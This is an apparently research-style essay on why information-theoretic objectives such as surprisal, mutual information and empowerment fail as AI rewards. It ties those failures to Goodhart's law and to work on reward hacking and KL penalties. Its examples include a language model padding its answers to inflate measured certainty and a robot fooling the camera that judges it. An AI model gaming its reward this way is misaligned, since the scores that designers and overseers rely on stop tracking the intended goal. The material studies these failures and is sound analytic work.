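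In another experiment, the encoders could discard information. The researchers added the same faint random pattern to both halves of each image, so an encoder that removed it would lose mutual information. The encoders started out copying their input almost exactly, which already maximised mutual information. Training them to increase an estimate of mutual information made them harder to reverse, apparently because they suppressed much of the pattern. This moved them away from the actual maximum but improved classification.

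Errors in an estimate can also be harmful. When researchers used a fixed copy of a language model to measure the model's certainty, the model learned to add an easy solved problem to every answer. These errors are a separate cause of failure from the invariance. More data or a better estimator can reduce them, but the reversed lamp would still get the maximum score with a perfect estimate of mutual information.

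There are also limits to how good an estimate can be. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that compute a safe minimum from $N$ samples, meaning a number that the true mutual information reaches or exceeds at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that for 50 samples or more, such a minimum will, with at least 96% probability, be no higher than

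$$2\ln N + 5$$

nats. A million samples can therefore guarantee about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion.

A sample reveals little about outcomes too rare to appear twice. Suppose somebody draws 1,000 cards from an unknown pack, replacing each one, and all 1,000 are different. The pack could be endless, but a pack of 50 million different cards would also give 1,000 different draws 99% of the time, and its entropy is only 25.6 bits. You therefore can't safely conclude from the draws alone that the entropy is higher than that. Estimates of mutual information face the same difficulty, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable.

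McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on artificial data with a true mutual information of 106.29 nats, using 128 samples at each training step. Contrastive predictive coding, a popular method, gave 4.85, which is the logarithm of 128 and the highest value it can give with that many samples. Estimating two entropies separately and subtracting them gave about 104.2. This second method has no guarantee, and the researchers tuned every method by comparing it with the true value, which nobody would have in practice. On pairs of unrelated news articles, the subtraction method gave −2.38 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

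A ceiling on the estimate limits what an agent can gain by maximising it, but may not prevent the wrong outcome. In the hall with four doors, the useless switches had a capacity of 9 bits and the doors 3.70. With 128 samples, the contrastive estimate cannot exceed 7 bits, so a robot that maximised it would still lock the doors and free the switches. With eight samples, the estimate cannot exceed 3 bits and would hardly differ between the switches and the doors, so the robot would still have no good reason to unlock the doors.

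### Where the cases differ

An objective that rewards less randomness does no harm of this kind if the agent can't influence or avoid the randomness. A weather forecaster has no influence over the rain, a newspaper that forecasts a bank run has some over its readers, and a robot that can reach the television's plug has a great deal over the television. A language model rewarded for certainty has the most direct influence, because the randomness is in its own output and training can remove it without changing anything else. An agent rewarded for curiosity, however, can get trapped watching the television even if it can't affect what the television shows.

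The effect on randomness can depend on the sign of a single term. Kiefer compares empowerment with maximum occupancy, an objective that rewards an agent for varied actions and for varied results. With equal weights, it pays

$$H(A \mid s) + H(S' \mid s, A)$$

per step, where $s$ is the current state and $S'$ the next one. Suppose that an agent presses one of two buttons at random. If the lamp obeys, the step earns 1 + 0 bits. If a hidden coin sets the colour, the step earns 1 + 1. Empowerment gives 1 bit for the obedient lamp and none for the coin, because it subtracts the second term instead of adding it. Both objectives reward variety, yet an agent that wanted more reward would repair the lamp under one of them and break it under the other. In simulations, agents that maximise occupancy can still look purposeful. Kiefer attributes this to the long horizon, since an agent that dies has no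 more variety to enjoy.

The harm also depends on whose variable the objective measures. An agent scored on its own observations can score well by facing a wall, while one scored on its certainty about the world has a reason to interfere with it. A language model scored on its own answers mainly makes those answers worse, and an assistant scored on how much control one person has may harm the people around her.

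Some failures appear under ordinary training, while others require an exceptionally capable agent. The television slows down a simple learner within its first training run. To fully exploit compression progress, an agent would need somebody to build an encryption device and would have to understand what the device was for. Rewarding certainty falls in between, because it often helps at first and does damage only as training continues. A forecast's possible error grows with the forecaster's influence on the outcome.

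Limiting optimisation therefore helps in only some cases. Stopping early is sensible when the first part of training improves the answers. It would not help the person in the hall, where the robot has only two options. Locking her in is useless but scores higher, so even a slight preference for higher scores is enough to make the robot do it.

### What each kind of repair adds

Subtracting noise requires the least from the designer of any repair. It removes the entropy from the average surprisal, as does comparing two forecasters. The designer needs an estimate of the noise or a second forecaster, but no information about what people want. Both repairs still depend only on probabilities, so the invariance applies fully to them. They can stop an agent from staring at static, but they can't give it a reason to study a disease before it studies the pebbles on a beach.

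Adding a distance between states removes much of the freedom to rename them. Suppose 50 positions lie at equal intervals along a corridor. There are about $3\times10^{64}$ ways to arrange their names, and all of them give the same mutual information, but only the original order and its reverse preserve every distance. Tschannen and colleagues suggest replacing the KL divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If a forecast puts all its probability on position 1, its Wasserstein distance from the truth is 1 interval when the robot is at position 2 and 49 intervals when it is at position 50. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases.

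A distance based on the number of steps between states comes from the world's dynamics, so nobody has to supply it. But it can't determine which end of the corridor is the good one. It also doesn't help when every state is one step from every other, as with television channels, and it favours changes that take a long time, whether or not they are useful.

Anchoring the measure to goals is the only one of these repairs that can separate the obedient lamp from the reversed one. It works by fixing some names. A list of goals does this, and so does a fixed distribution $\tilde p$ over the outcomes that an agent is supposed to expect. Any ordinary reward $u(o)$ can take this form. If

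$$\tilde p(o) = \frac{2^{u(o)}}{Z}, \qquad\text{then}\qquad -\log_2 \tilde p(o) = \log_2 Z - u(o),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Minimising average surprisal under $\tilde p$ is then the same as maximising average reward. For example, if the designer gives a cure a probability of 0.999 and a death 0.001, the cure costs 0.0014 bits and the death costs 9.97. The values are all in $\tilde p$, and the logarithm adds none. Kiefer says that in practice such a distribution functions much like an explicit reward. Chen and Prokopenko accordingly separate purely intrinsic measures from "hybrid" ones, which include an outside target or preference.

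A designer can list goals without specifying a complete reward. A list of rooms that a person might want to enter is easier to write than a ranking of the rooms, and it is enough to make a robot prefer the doors over the switches. But the designer still has to choose and divide the goals, and Heitzig and Potham's score favours certain outcomes even with a good list.

If an operator uses a measure only for monitoring, training doesn't reward the system for scrambling an interface or adding useless switches. The limits on estimation are also less of a problem. A service with four possible tasks can reveal at most 2 bits about which one a user wants, and a modest number of sessions is enough to estimate that. But the formula is the same, so the invariance still applies and the operator still needs records of what users were trying to do. The protection also weakens if a company keeps whichever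 version of its system scores best, because the company is then optimising the measure through selection, even without training on it.

### Measures that include what is at stake

Decision theory has long had a way to make information depend on its use. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard asked what a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid. The answer is the difference between what the company can expect to earn with the information and without it. For a fact $X$, an action $a$ and a payoff $u$, the value is

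$$V(X) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid X, a]\Bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a].$$

Information that would not change the decision is worth nothing, however many bits it contains.

Suppose Washburn's commander scores 1 for hitting an enemy tank, −20 for hitting a friendly one, and 0 for holding fire. The tank is an enemy with probability 0.9, so without more information, firing would score 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, and he should hold fire. If he could learn which side the tank was on, he would fire only at enemies, nine times in ten, and score 0.9 on average. This information therefore raises his average score by 0.9, although it contains only 0.469 bits. Learning whether the tank's serial number is odd or even would give him 1 bit but would not raise his average score.

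Swapping the probabilities of friend and enemy leaves the entropy at 0.469 bits but reduces the value of the information to 0.1, because the target is less often an enemy. With the original probabilities and a penalty of 5 instead of 20 for hitting a friend, the information would be worth 0.5, because firing without it would already gain 0.4. This measure depends on the labels "friend" and "enemy" and on the stakes because somebody supplied a payoff for every combination of action and fact.

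*The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what a planner should spend on any survey. An agent that used this standard to seek information would leave the pebbles alone unless a decision depended on them. But the formula measures only what knowledge is worth once the agent has it. If the agent finds out whether a drug is fatal by giving it to a patient, the harm to her has to be subtracted separately.

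Economists have combined the two traditions. Behringer and Belavkin (2023), in *The Value of Information and Circular Settings*, build on Shannon and the mathematician Ruslan Stratonovich to define the value of information as a single number that takes account of an agent's preferences. *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2024) adds that the receiver's computing capacity matters too. This seems right for an encrypted message, which may be worth a great deal to someone who can decrypt it and nothing to anyone else. All these approaches need preferences or decisions as an input, and a designer who chose an information measure had hoped to avoid specifying them.

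Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to avoid payoffs by asking what information a system needs to continue existing. They scramble the system's information about its surroundings and compare the result with the actual system. For example, if birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where, moving them to random forests destroys the match between memory and food, and more of them die within the year. Moving rocks to random fields makes almost no difference to how many turn to dust, so a rock's correlations with its field have little value to it. The value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

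They then scramble only part of the information, as much as they can without reducing the system's ability to survive. The information that remains is the semantic information. In their example, an organism has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival, so only 1 of its 1,001 bits is meaningful. By the same standard, knowing the positions of the seven switches in the hall would not be meaningful to the person standing there.

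The calculation requires the scientist to choose a viability function, which measures how well the system is surviving. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's states. They argue that this differs from supplying a payoff because it applies to any physical system, and because an agent nearly always has to survive to do whatever else it is trying to do. They also hope that researchers may be able to derive a viability function objectively from the dynamics of the system and its surroundings.

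Low entropy is necessary but not sufficient for survival in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense. Suppose a machine has 1,024 possible states and works in only 16 of them. If the entropy of its state is 8 bits, it can be working at most about half the time. If the entropy is zero, it could be working always or never. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this problem and note that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so the measure might not detect a change from one to the other. They propose the measure for analysing systems. If negative entropy were used as an assistant's reward, it would recreate the dark-room problem, because a frozen body varies less than a living one.

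The scientist could instead measure the probability that the system is in a state that allows it to survive. This would exclude the frozen body, but it requires a list of those states. For the bacterium *E. coli*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ arrangements of its atoms is alive, and they describe identifying the living ones as incredibly challenging. Even a complete list would cover only survival, so if the person in the hall would be equally safe in all four rooms, an assistant could not use it to tell which one she wants to enter.

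## How these failures relate to Goodhart's law and specification gaming

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which they named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In a regressional failure, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes a proxy that equals the goal plus independent noise. If the goal and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance, each extra point on the proxy brings half a point of the goal on average. Raising the proxy therefore still improves the goal, but by less than the proxy score suggests.

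An extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range where it correlated with the goal. Taller people may generally be better at basketball, but some of the tallest people have growth disorders that make it hard to play. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two, causal and adversarial failures. In a causal failure, the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so changing one may not change the other. For example, a short child won't grow by joining a basketball team. In an adversarial failure, other people game the proxy, as when a candidate stands on tiptoe to be measured.

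Curiosity fits the regressional kind at first. Average surprisal includes irreducible randomness, so an agent that uses it to choose places chooses partly for randomness. The failure becomes extremal once the agent settles in front of a television, where surprise is no longer correlated with new places. The encryption device is also an extremal failure, because compression progress tracked scientific discovery only while nobody built such devices. The fifty poses and the hall full of useless switches are extremal too, because they score highly on control only by being so far from what designers had in mind.

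Two of the cases are mainly of the causal kind. In VizDoom, a player who dodges fireballs sees a more predictable world, but SMiRL agents could also make their world predictable by dying and returning to the start. A language model tends to be more confident when it is right because its earlier training taught it both the answer and the confidence, so raising the confidence directly doesn't supply a missing answer. Forecasting fits the causal kind less well. The logarithmic score measures honesty correctly as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event, so the problem comes from an extra causal link from the forecast to the event, rather than a missing link.

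None of the seven cases needs an adversary, although a rival could certainly park a television in front of a curious delivery robot.

The reversed lamp doesn't fit any of the four, which all describe a relation between proxy and goal that holds at first and then weakens or breaks. Mutual information gives the obedient lamp and the reversed lamp the same score before any optimisation. The four also fit poorly for a language model that is right 40% of the time on a problem, because rewarding certainty favours the wrong answer from the first update.

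### Whether the agents are gaming anything

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues collected a long list of cases in which AI systems satisfied their specifications in unintended ways. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the list and describes several such cases. A boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. An evolved circuit that was supposed to generate its own oscillation instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the model that judged its success.

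An agent can do exactly what its formula rewards and still be gaming the specification, as the boat did. Whether behavior counts as specification gaming depends on a purpose outside the formula, and most of the seven cases have one. The clearest example is the language model that added an easy, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its measured certainty. A model that settles on its own wrong answer also counts, although it gets there by small training steps without finding a clever loophole.

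Some failures in this report are not specification gaming. The SMiRL agent that never reached the safe room in *HauntedHouse* performed poorly on its objective. An ideal knowledge seeker that catalogues pebbles is gaming its specification only if its designer wanted useful knowledge rather than knowledge of any kind.

Some researchers distinguish gaming from tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. Under this distinction, the delusion box would count as tampering and the television would count as gaming. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state description included the effects of tampering.

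### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes fewer than $L$ of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot can always gain reward by moving resources from those attributes to the ones its reward includes.

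Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the reward counts only revenue and engagement. On the way to its optimum, the site can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility is 20, and someone who checked then would conclude that the proxy worked. If no attribute can fall below zero, the site ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1.

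A second theorem states that the loss has no limit when no amount of one attribute can make up for an endless fall in another and the neglected attributes can fall far enough. The paper shows that the person can do better by changing the proxy at intervals or by letting the reward refer to the whole state.

The first theorem applies to an assistant rewarded for one person's control. Suppose the assistant can divide a supply of computing time between Ann and Ben, and more time gives either of them more capacity. If the reward counts only Ann's capacity, the assistant gives Ben as little time as possible. The theorem doesn't explain the useless switches. It assumes that more of whatever the reward measures is good for the person, but the switches raise her capacity without doing her any good.

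### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues ask when optimising a proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the pair is unhackable, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. Their main theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

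The theorem applies directly to curiosity once the agent's model is perfect. The average surprisal of an action is then a fixed number for each state and action, namely the entropy of what follows. Suppose a robot can spend each step in one of three rooms:

| Room | Surprise per step (bits) | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory | 1 | 3 |
| Observatory | 4 | 4 |

The rooms rank in the same order in both columns, but the pair of measures is hackable because a robot can increase its average surprise while reducing its average value. A robot that always works in the laboratory averages 1 bit and a value of 3, while one that divides its time equally between the store and the observatory averages 2 bits and a value of 2. Surprise would be safe to optimise here only if the values were spaced like the entropies, for example 0, 2 and 8.

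If the robot had to pick one room and stay there, the pair would be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it and doesn't give every policy the same value. They don't claim that a designer's proxy will be one of these.

The theorem also covers an agent rewarded for the empowerment of each state it visits, since each state's empowerment is also fixed. It does not cover an agent rewarded for the entropy of its location. Always staying in the store or always staying in the laboratory scores 0 bits, but dividing time equally between them scores 1 bit, and no fixed reward for each room can produce those scores. Such measures can still be hackable under the definition. With buttons pressed at random, the mutual information between button and colour is 0.531 bits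 for a lamp that shows the right colour nine times in ten, but 1 bit for a perfectly reversed lamp, which never shows the right colour.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if training would never reach the two policies that they rank in opposite orders.

### Proxies that work under familiar behaviour

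Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe how a designer imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a proxy that correlates with success under that behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. But an agent that controlled some of the cars and maximised average speed blocked the motorway's entrance ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

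Their definition therefore refers to a base policy, such as normal human driving. A reward is a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if optimising it can result in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

Capacity can meet this definition. Suppose a porter runs the hall with four doors and seven useless switches. On 50% of occasions he unlocks the doors, and the person's capacity is 3.70 bits. On 49% he leaves everything locked, and her capacity is 0 bits. On 1% he locks the doors and frees the switches, and her capacity is 9 bits. She can reach the room she wants only if the doors are unlocked. Under the porter's behaviour, capacity and success have a correlation of 0.89, so anyone who studied his records would think capacity an excellent proxy. A robot that maximised capacity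 would lock the doors and free the switches every time, and her success rate would fall from 50% to zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average gain over the base policy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have improved.

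*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition, which it calls less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It claims to provide a method for repairing a proxy until it is no longer hackable by this definition.

### An information measure as a limit

Developers commonly train language models from human feedback with a different limit. They first train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then train the language model to maximise

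$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $U$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Here the KL divergence isn't the target. The reward model supplies the preferences, and the divergence restrains the language model from straying into responses where the reward model is unreliable.

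In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a language model moves away from its starting point. Human labels are expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. The researchers used its judgements to train smaller reward models, then optimised against those. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the language model simply wrote $n$ responses and kept the one with the best score, the large model's score followed

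$$R = d(\alpha - \beta_n d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_n$ are constants fitted to the data. By this formula, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta_n$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula from tests with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

A KL penalty did not raise the best score the large model gave at any given distance from the starting policy. It acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

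*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not very rare. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. The language model could raise the frequency of responses with errors above 1,000 to 1%, which would add about 15 to its average reward and require about 0.15 nats of divergence. Producing responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 times would add just as much reward but require only 0.0003 nats. The model can therefore reach any average reward, however high, while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and becoming no more useful.

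If the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, both strategies require about 10 nats, so the trick no longer works. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed in this way and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper bound, then average usefulness grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for responses with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and added only about 0.02 to the average reward. These results don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it occurs because the errors depend on usefulness, so that responses which exploit the reward model also tend to be bad.

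El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence.

Heavy tails explain little about the seven cases. Information between 50 equally likely skills and states can't exceed 5.64 bits, so it has no tail. Surprisal has no fixed upper limit, but if a forecaster's probabilities are right and there are $N$ possible outcomes, the chance of a surprisal above $t$ bits is below $N \times 2^{-t}$, which shrinks exponentially. In the hall, the damage comes from dependence, because the robot gains its 9 useless bits by locking the doors.

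The hall also shows that the choice of limit matters. The table gives the behaviour that scores highest under each objective, starting from the porter's habits. The first column gives her success rate.

| Objective | Unlocks the doors | Locks everything | Frees the switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the porter) | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Capacity | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Capacity minus KL divergence in bits | 54% | 4% | 42% |
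| The same, with the best weight on the KL term | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| Capacity with the $\chi^2$ penalty from the bound | 91% | 0% | 9% |

Freeing the switches every time adds only 6.64 bits of KL divergence, because KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio that measures how unusual the behaviour is. The $\chi^2$ divergence grows with the ratio itself. A designer needs some knowledge of the true goal to set either weight well, because calculating $r$ requires it.

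Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar advantage in larger simulations. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The chatbot's true reward came from a larger reward model.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
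| Proxy, KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

The insulin result shows why comparing states as well as actions can matter. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in action, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers picked the best penalty strength for each method by looking at the true reward, which a designer couldn't do in practice, but they found that the $\chi^2$ limit worked over a wider range of strengths.

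### Catastrophe from competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They compare ignorance about how to act with ignorance about what to reward. A robot with an untrained network for choosing actions will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two, so the danger comes from the agent's skill at maximising its reward.

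Their theorem gives the least information a reward must contain about the designer's preferences to keep performance above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\,D\bigl(\text{threshold}\,\|\,\text{arbitrary}\bigr).$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ is the proxy, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. The divergence is between two yes-or-no events, one with probability equal to the threshold and the other with probability slightly above what the best arbitrary reward achieves. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is at most 0.001, the proxy must then contain at least 4,000 bits of information about what the designer wants.

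Choosing an information measure as an objective conveys very little about what the designer wants. If she chooses among the 24 intrinsic objectives that Keller and colleagues compared, based only on her preferences and before seeing how each one works in the environment, her choice conveys at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits. Under the theorem's assumptions, a capable enough agent would then perform catastrophically whichever objective she chose.

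The theorem covers only rewards for single outcomes, so it can cover compression progress, which depends only on what the agent has observed, but not empowerment, which depends on what else could have happened. It also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other outcome's value and of what the agent can attain. Under that assumption, valuable outcomes are scattered at random among the possible futures, so no formula that ignores preferences could be expected to find them. In a video game, by contrast, novelty and progress go together because designers build the levels that way. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

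They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. If a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behaviour, some proxy with arbitrarily little information can still improve on that behaviour. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and it need not be any of the 24. Limiting the agent's competence would not help in the hall either, because locking four doors takes almost none.

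### Ordinary proxies or a class of their own

There is a good case that information measures are ordinary proxies. Surprise in games and capacity in the porter's hall correlate with success when behaviour is familiar, but optimisation breaks the correlation, as it does for average speed on a motorway. The general theorems apply unmodified to several information measures. Rewards written for a particular task also go wrong, as the boat's did, so a reward can fail even when it doesn't ignore meaning.

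The case for treating these failures as a separate class is that relabelling doesn't change information measures, so no combination of them can distinguish the obedient lamp from the reversed one. An ordinary proxy such as average speed does distinguish fast traffic from slow traffic, and a designer can add a term for waiting time on the ramps. Designers can also know the limit of information measures before running any experiment, whereas they usually discover an ordinary proxy's flaws only when an agent exploits them.

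The correlation between capacity and success also has to come entirely from the surroundings. If the porter freed the switches 20% of the time and left everything locked 30% of the time, the correlation would fall from 0.89 to 0.02, even though the formula and the hall would be the same. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a definition of reward hacking should exclude rewards that are clearly unrelated to the goal. By that standard, capacity would barely count as a proxy after this change, though it did before.

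Information measures therefore seem to fail in the same way as other proxies, though what can repair them is unusual. In the hall, the $\chi^2$ penalty corrected capacity as an objective because the porter rarely freed the switches, and his habits reflected what people wanted from the building. The KL penalty in training from human feedback similarly depends on a starting model that people have already taught to write sensibly. Neither penalty takes account of what outcomes mean, so each would work just as strongly to preserve the habits of a bad porter or a badly trained model.
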